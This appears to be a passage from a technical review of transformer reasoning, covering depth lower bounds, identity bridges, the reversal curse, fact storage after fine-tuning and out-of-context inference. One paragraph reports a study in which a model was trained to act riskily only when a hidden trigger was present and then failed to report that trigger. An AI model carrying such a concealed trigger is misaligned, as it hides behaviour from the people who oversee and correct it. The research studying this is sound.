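Several proofs show that a transformer needs more than one layer to follow a chain of facts. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n people, then asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that one attention layer must get some of these questions wrong if

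n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p,

where H is the number of heads, d is the length of each head's output and p is the number of bits per number. With 96 heads, outputs of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, this happens when each list has more than about 14,000 entries.

In the proof, three people run the layer together. Faye knows the professions, Grace knows the mothers, and Xavier has to answer the question. Each head outputs a weighted average, so Faye only has to send Xavier her part of the weighted sum and her total weight. Over all heads, this takes H(d + 1)p bits. But a list that assigns one of n professions to each of n people takes n log₂ n bits to specify. If Faye sends fewer bits, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which list is true.

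Even a single lookup step can require two layers. In the induction heads task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer can do this only if its size, measured as the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the number of bits, grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Two layers can do it with the number of heads and the vector length fixed, and a number of bits that grows only logarithmically.

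*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k such steps in a row, so three layers are enough for two steps. It also proves that depth must grow in proportion to log k if the model's width is limited and a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds. The paper's trained models followed this pattern, with four layers handling up to four steps, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to 16.

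Later lower bounds do not depend on such a conjecture. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a decoder-only transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence unless its size grows with the functions' domain. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) shows that one attention layer with k heads cannot follow k + 1 steps, so a single head cannot follow two steps, even with unlimited vector length and precision.

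These lower bounds are consistent with the one-layer results on two-hop reasoning because they concern facts listed in the prompt. The same weights must work for every possible list, so information about the list has to pass through the attention heads while the model computes its answer. In the identity-bridge experiments, the facts are fixed before anyone asks the question, and the prompt names only a subject and one or two relations. Training can store a direct association between Raul and France, so the head only has to look it up. In Peng and colleagues' story, this is like giving Xavier the combined list in advance.

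The shortcut works only for facts that the weights already contain. If a prompt says that Raul has moved to Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan, the stored association still points to France, and the lower bounds again limit what the model can do with the new facts.

### Identity bridges in natural text

Sentences such as "Paris is Paris" are rare, but ordinary text repeats names constantly, so a model often has to predict "Paris" after seeing it earlier in the same passage. Training on these repetitions might serve as an identity bridge. Lin and colleagues tested whether training checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, could repeat the names of bridge entities. The checkpoints did so with consistently high accuracy, and the researchers conclude that pretraining already provides something like an identity bridge. However, a model can repeat a name by copying it from the prompt without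 connecting it to any stored facts.

They also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts from TwoHopFact, a collection of two-hop questions such as where the author of a novel was born. They then tested the models on prompts that skipped the middle step, saying that a novel "was born in the city of". The probability of the correct city rose strongly when fine-tuning had taught the model to answer the full question, but only slightly when the model still failed. Results were similar on MuSiQue, another collection of multi-step questions.

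This is consistent with a direct association between the novel and the city. But a model that reasons in two steps could behave the same way, since it might treat the odd prompt as a reference to the author.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added bridges directly to the training data to overcome the reversal curse. If a model learns that Alice's husband is Bob, the small table has one known entry, for the answer "Bob" given "Alice". The bridges, which map Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob, add two more, and minimizing the nuclear norm fills in the last one, "Alice" given "Bob".

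In the factorized model with fixed attention, the correct wife provably has no lead over other wives without the identity bridges and a positive lead over every other name with them. The proof assumes that the solution is unique and that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites. The task is also equivalent to inferring an implication from a fact. The model is trained on the subject "Alice's husband", whose name is Bob and whose wife is Alice, and tested on the subject Bob, for whom the data give only the name.

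In a pretrained model, the wording of the bridge made a large difference. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. With plain bridges such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to name the wife. About 60% of the time it copied the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob was Bob. The researchers then rewrote Alice's bridge as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each original fact six times. Accuracy on the reversed questions rose to about 50%, compared with almost zero after training on the original facts alone. Parent-and-child pairs gave similar results.

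Accuracy reached nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% when names had three tokens. It also depended on weight decay. Accuracy was 12% at a strength of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The rise agrees with the theory, since weight decay strengthens the preference for a small nuclear norm, but the fall at higher values needs another explanation. The main experiments used 0.30, which gave the highest accuracy on the test questions, so the 50% figure is somewhat optimistic.

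These results make it less likely that ordinary repetition supplies effective bridges. Names were repeated throughout Llama's pretraining data, yet the model could not reverse the new facts, and training it on more examples of plain repetition taught it to copy. The version that worked contains the word "wife" and gives Alice as the answer, so it is much closer to the reversed fact than "Alice leads to Alice" is. Sentences like the version that worked are probably rare in natural text.

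## What pretrained models do, compared with the simplified ones

The pretrained Llama model was trained on a great deal of text before it learned about the invented couples, whereas the simplified attention head starts with no knowledge of the world. The head also has one layer instead of dozens, and it has no feedforward layers (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Its token vectors are perpendicular, so "Paris" starts out no closer to "France" than to "Japan". Its training data also states each fact in only one wording.

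### Where a pretrained model stores a new fact

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned the open model OLMo-7B on facts about where 20 invented people live, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then asked it which language people speak in John Doe's city. The fine-tuning data mentioned no languages, so the model had to combine the new fact with knowledge from pretraining. In a second task, they taught the model that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and asked it to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

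To see which layers mattered, the researchers kept some layers at their pretrained weights during fine-tuning. The table gives the mean rank of the correct answer among 20 candidates, where 0 is perfect and 9.5 is random:

| Layers kept fixed | Language question | Temple question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All 32 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly except when all the layers were fixed. It can therefore store a fact in early or late layers, but where it stores the fact determines which conclusions it can draw from it.

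Feng and colleagues conclude that the model looks up two facts in turn: early layers find the city, and late layers find the language. This is the first of Evans's two mechanisms, while the simplified head uses the second. However, the factorized head could produce the same pattern if pretraining had already given Tokyo and Japanese similar vectors in W_O. With W_O fixed, the head can learn John Doe's city only by moving his vector toward Tokyo's, which also raises the score of Japanese. With W_V fixed, it can learn the city by changing Tokyo's vector in W_O, which doesn't help Japanese. For the temple question, the roles of W_O and W_V are reversed, provided that the temple and Tokyo have similar vectors in W_V. The freezing experiment supports the idea that conclusions spread through shared vectors, but it doesn't show whether the model finds the city before the language.

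*Dynamic Weight Grafting* copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained one and finds that models retrieve new facts in two places, at the tokens of the name and at the last token before the answer. Some facts required both places, while for others either was enough. The simplified head retrieves facts only at the last token.

For the language question, Feng and colleagues found that the most important weight changes were in feedforward layers at the name's tokens. This finding fits the theory poorly, because the theory concerns the output-value matrix of an attention head. A feedforward layer also multiplies by two trained matrices, but it applies a nonlinear function between them, so the identity relating the size of two factors to the nuclear norm of their product no longer holds.

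### The order of training

The simplified models so far were trained on all their data together. *Feature Resemblance* also proves results for training in two phases, where the second changes only the upper layer. If the facts about all subjects come first and the implications of the training subjects come second, the model infers every unseen implication. If the facts about the training subjects come last, the model still fits the data but does no better than guessing on unseen implications. The lower layer then never learns that a training subject and a test subject share a fact, so their vectors stay nearly perpendicular. Fine-tuned models with up to eight billion parameters also did much worse when the facts about the training subjects came last.

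Feng and colleagues tested how the order of training data affects these inferences. They assigned a random animal to each of 20 cities, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger", where "dax" and "wug" are invented verbs. They trained OLMo-7B on the facts and implications for 80 people in one of three orders: facts first, implications first, or both mixed together. They then trained it on only the facts about 20 new people and tested whether it could name their animals. It did much better after the mixed and facts-first orders than after the implications-first order, though it made some correct inferences even then.

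Both studies find that learning implications before the matching facts is harmful, but the results agree only loosely because the experiment presented the new people's facts last, an order that neither theorem covers. In the theorems' setup, inference would fail with this order even after facts-first training, because the lower layer would no longer change and could not align a new person's vector with those of other people in the same city. OLMo could still change its early layers, which the freezing experiment showed matter for this kind of inference.

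The factorized head, by contrast, gives no reason to expect an order effect. Facts and implications are interchangeable in it, so swapping the two verbs, and the cities with the animals, turns one training order into the other. When the head starts to learn "dax Tokyo" for a new person, the tiger's lead over other animals grows in proportion to the similarity between the vectors for Tokyo and tiger, which is the same in both directions. If facts and implications are equally numerous and the starting weights are comparable, the first training step on a new person should therefore help equally after either order.

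Feng and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how the model learns an implication. If it has already learned that John Doe is linked to Tokyo, it can learn a step from Tokyo to tiger that applies to anyone linked to Tokyo. If it is trained on the implication first, it can only memorize the link between John Doe and the tiger.

They tested this by moving the learned step between models. They recorded how the weights changed while a model already trained on the facts learned the implications, then added this change to another copy of OLMo, which had learned different cities for the same people. The mean rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A weight change from a model that had learned the implications without the facts improved it only to 8.38. After the first transfer, the animals that matched the old cities had a mean rank of 3.30, so the model had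 also partly memorized individual answers.

The effects were weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, and depended on the learning rate. Even OLMo could learn the facts equally well at two learning rates but infer their implications much better at one than at the other.

### Facts that a model knows but cannot build on

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used the training order that succeeds in the theorem. The model learned the facts in pretraining, such as that Paris and Munich are in Europe. They then assigned a random animal to each continent and fine-tuned the model to name the right animal for some places, such as a crab for Paris. The fine-tuning data never mentioned continents or the rule linking them to animals. Finally, they tested whether the model also answered "crab" for Munich.

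The researchers repeated this experiment for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned the training examples perfectly, but success on new subjects varied greatly between relations. The best predictor of this success was how well a linear probe could read the original fact from the pretrained model's internal vector for the subject. Across relations, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and generalization was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The model's accuracy on the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The probe still predicted generalization after the researchers controlled for this accuracy, the numbers of answers and subjects, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text.

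The simplified theory offers an explanation. If places in Europe share a direction in the model's internal space, a probe can find that direction, and training that associates an animal with it also associates the animal with every European place. But the head cannot represent the facts that pretrained models recall and fail to build on, because its scores are linear in the subject's vector, so a linear probe can read any fact it recalls. In a deep model, later layers can recover a fact from a vector even when no linear probe can find it there.

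The models' mistakes fit this explanation. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the wrong animal, the researchers looked up which continent that animal stood for. Across all relations, the probe's three most likely answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% after the researchers shuffled the errors. The pretrained model's own three most likely answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most errors remained unexplained, and the evidence for a causal link is indirect because nobody altered the vectors to see whether generalization changed.

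### Linear links between answers

In the factorized head's solution, when there are at least as many training subjects as test subjects, each name contributes to the language scores exactly as it does to the city scores. The theory therefore also predicts that a linear map takes one set of scores to the other, even for people whose language the model has never seen.

Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, found such maps in pretrained models. They completed prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of" with 10,000 different words for X. They fitted a linear map from the city logits to the country logits on half of the words and tested it on the other half. They then taught Llama 3.2 3B new facts of the first kind and checked whether the model also changed its answer to the second prompt in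 the right way:

| Link | Correlation of predicted and actual logits | New facts that carried over | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 0.89 | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| Fruit to color | 0.48 | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| Chief executive to company | 0.55 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| X + 1 to X + 2 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 9.1% |

The last row shows that a strong linear link does not guarantee correct inferences. The map for arithmetic mostly copied each number to itself, so a model that learned "X + 1 = 3" also tended to answer 3 for X + 2. Some links between cities and countries were also wrong. The map connected Indianapolis more strongly to India than to the United States, and after learning that someone lived in Indianapolis, the model placed that person in India. The same kind of link produced both correct and false inferences, much as the simplified theory predicts. But the theory's false answers come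 from coincidences in the new training data, whereas the Indianapolis error came from a link already in the model, which may reflect the similar spelling of "Indianapolis" and "India".

To find the source of the links, Peng and colleagues kept a Llama 3 model's pretrained vocabulary vectors but replaced all its middle layers with an average over the tokens and a single new feedforward network. The small network first learned from 1,024 paired examples which country goes with each city, such as China with Shanghai. It then learned the cities of 128 new people and named the right country for 97.7% of them. When they mismatched the pairs, for example putting Shanghai in Japan and Paris in China, accuracy fell to 22.7%.

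The first result supports the theory's claim that a shallow model is enough. The second is harder to reconcile with the theory, in which the head starts with perpendicular vectors and learns any pairing equally easily. When the vectors for Paris and France already overlap, learning a new fact about Paris also raises the score for France, regardless of the pairings in the training data. This overlap may also explain why Huang and colleagues' five fine-tuned models usually ranked real languages higher than mismatched ones.

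### Memory as a map

A model can also develop overlapping vectors without any prior knowledge. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on a network in which many separate paths lead out from a central node. The models memorized every connection between neighboring nodes and saw some of the complete paths. For the remaining paths, they had to name all the nodes between the center and a given endpoint.

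The first step is the hardest because the model has to identify which of the center's neighbors leads to the endpoint. If the model stored the connections as a lookup table, it would have to trace the whole path back from the endpoint without any training on the intermediate steps. The researchers argue that the time to learn this should grow exponentially with the path's length. Their transformers nevertheless succeeded on very large networks. Nodes on the same path had acquired similar vectors, so the model could find the right neighbor with a single comparison.

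The two forms of memory correspond closely to the two versions of the attention head. In a lookup table, as in the non-factorized model, the vectors Φ are fixed and nearly perpendicular, and the score linking node u to node v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where W is a trained matrix. In geometric memory, as in the factorized model, the score is Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v), and training arranges the vectors directly. Geometric memory appeared even when nothing limited the rank, and even when it took as much space as a lookup table. This agrees with the run in which the factorized head generalized with an inner dimension of 128.

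Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace this preference, in a model that consists of little more than the node vectors, to the way cross-entropy training tends to emphasize the leading directions in the data. They leave the question open for deep models. The small model also formed a clearer map than the transformer did. A transformer's middle layers also have room for a lookup table, so the simplified theory may overstate how far facts spread in deep models. The large networks also had to be trained on each connection in both directions, in line with the reversal curse.

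### Varied wording

A model that memorizes a fact in one wording may be unable to use it in another. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models that memorized invented biographies of 100,000 people, with more than 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact. When fine-tuned on questions about half of the people, the models could answer almost no questions about the other half, even with 1,350 exposures to each biography. Models succeeded when the pretraining data presented the same facts in varied forms.

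A model trained on running text can tie a fact about Raul to the surrounding sentences rather than to his name, and a question that contains only his name will then not retrieve it. The simplified head cannot fail in this way, because it stores everything it learns about Raul in Raul's column.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyzes this effect theoretically. Its model has an attention layer and a feedforward layer, learns facts in several templates during pretraining and then learns a question format during fine-tuning. The paper proves that the model can answer questions about facts that fine-tuning did not revisit, with exponentially small error, if the fine-tuning examples cover enough of the combinations of relation and template in which it stored facts. Coverage improves with more pretraining templates per fact and more fine-tuning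 examples. With too little coverage, the facts remain in the weights but the model cannot retrieve them in the new format. The result covers recall but not unseen implications, and a theory that combines the two is still missing.

### Inferring something that no document states

Out-of-context reasoning includes abilities that the fact-and-implication task does not represent. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), language models trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities could identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Other models learned from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased, or learned from input-output pairs what a function does.

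In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on such tasks with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a product of two thin trained matrices to them. At 40 positions in two unrelated texts, almost all of what one LoRA layer added to the model's internal vectors lay along a single direction. They then trained a single vector in place of the matrices. For the city and function tasks, they added it wherever the code name of the city or function appeared. The vector worked as well as LoRA or better.

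This resembles what the factorized head does with Raul. Training moves the vector of a new name until the model's existing weights give the right answers, and the model also gets other properties right because it applies the same weights to the same vector. But pretraining has already linked the name Paris to its distances, country and landmarks, while the factorized head has to learn such links from the training subjects.

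Other observations fit the theory less well. Five training runs on the same function produced vectors with little resemblance to one another. They also differed from the obvious candidate, the average internal vector for the real concept minus the one for the code name. If training had always found one smallest solution, the runs would have produced the same vector. In a deep nonlinear network, many different vectors can apparently trigger the same concept.

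Some of the tasks concern the model's own behavior. After training on examples in which it always chose the riskier option, Gemma could identify itself as risk-seeking, although the data never labeled the options. A single vector was again enough to produce this effect. When the training examples showed cautious choices instead, the words most closely associated with the learned direction included "cautious" and "lowering". A direction for risk that influences both choices and descriptions would explain the result, but the data contain no pairing of facts that the nuclear norm could complete.

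A model can learn a conditional behavior without being able to describe it. When the model was trained to take risks only if a trigger appeared in the prompt, both LoRA and the single vector produced the right choices on nearly all new examples, but the model did worse than before training at reporting that it had such a trigger.

The theory is further from explaining the reverse ability, acting on a description. In the Pangolin experiment of Berglund and colleagues, the model had to reply in German. The simplified head could learn to output the word "German" when asked for Pangolin's language, but it has no way to turn that word into German sentences.

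### Comparing two entities

Training only the vectors of new tokens isolates another part of the mechanism, because the model's other weights stay fixed. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, trained the tokens' vectors on statements such as "a is smaller than b" and "b is smaller than c", and then asked whether a is smaller than c. They also tested equality and inclusion. The models did better than chance on most tests but did not answer every question consistently.

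In an earlier version of the study, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), Llama and Mistral both averaged 45% accuracy when the training data contained only the statements needed to derive the answers, below the 50% of random guessing. With additional examples, including false statements, Llama averaged 65% and Mistral 60%.

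Accuracy on the size comparisons rose with the distance between the two tokens in the order. This fits the idea that training arranges the tokens roughly along a line, which makes distant tokens easier to tell apart. If the models instead followed the chain of statements when asked, distant tokens would require more steps and should be harder. Shaki and colleagues therefore conclude that most of the reasoning happens during training. In the simplified theory, too, the premises are combined during training. The head itself could not do the task, however, because it adds up contributions from the tokens without regard to their positions, so it would give the same answer to "Is a smaller than b?" and "Is b smaller than a?"

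### Several steps without written reasoning

Some frontier models from 2025 can answer questions that require combining two or even three recalled facts without writing anything before the answer. One such question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to recall that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. Text that directly connects the two facts must be rare, so the model probably has not memorized the answer.

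The factorized head could store a link from Swift to Cela if its training data included the right identity bridges. But it could not also name Orhan Pamuk, the winner in the year of Swift's first album, for the same reason that it could not keep Raul's country of birth apart from his country of residence. Answering both questions requires layers that build on one another, which the simplified theory leaves out.

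### What scale could change

The factorized head generalized with an inner dimension of only 4, so the theory does not require a large model. But Berglund and colleagues cite evidence that out-of-context reasoning becomes more sophisticated in larger models. The evidence comes from a study using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects an answer. The theory alone cannot explain this trend, so the explanation must involve something the head lacks.

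Larger models may organize their knowledge better before they are fine-tuned on the new facts. Peng and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In larger models, the linear maps from cities to countries matched the real world more often, but the maps from chief executives to companies did not clearly improve. Mehri and Schütze found that the link between linear readability and generalization was about equally strong at every model size. If more facts are linearly readable in larger models, new inferences would succeed more often even if fine-tuning works the same way. Comparing models of different sizes from one family on the same relations could test this.

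Larger models may also do better because they usually have more layers in which to form and use an intermediate result. The model also has to understand what it reads. In the Pangolin task, the prompt names only Latent AI, so the model has to connect the company to its chatbot and the chatbot's description to a way of answering. A small model might fail at any of these steps even if gradient descent favors the same kind of solution in models of every size.

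### How to look for the mechanism in a large model

A correct inference doesn't show how the model made it. The theory's most distinctive claim is that training two matrices separately lets a model apply an implication to new subjects, while training their product as one matrix does not. Researchers could test this by training a change to one weight matrix in a pretrained model and keeping all other weights fixed. They would train the change once as a single matrix and once as a product of two matrices, both starting small and with an inner dimension large enough to express any change. The training data would contain invented people and arbitrary pairings. If the model extends the pairings to new people only when the two matrices are trained separately, this supports the theory. If both versions do so equally well, overlap between existing vectors is a more likely cause. The LoRA experiments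 on Gemma trained only the two-matrix version, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A second test would measure how strongly the model makes the inference. For each test subject, researchers would record how far the logit of the paired implication exceeds those of the other implications. They would subtract the lead that it had before fine-tuning and divide the result by the corresponding figure for training subjects. They would then repeat the experiment with the same number of training subjects and more test subjects. With four training subjects per pair, the factorized head with fixed attention predicts these ratios:

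| Test subjects per pair | Early in training | At the nuclear-norm solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

If the model instead looks up the city and then the language, the ratio should barely change with the number of other people's cities it has learned. A falling ratio would point to the nuclear norm, and a rising one to the early dynamics of the factorized model. Real fine-tuning runs are short, so a rising ratio is the more likely sign of the proposed mechanism. Mean ranks, which Huang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues report, cannot distinguish these cases.
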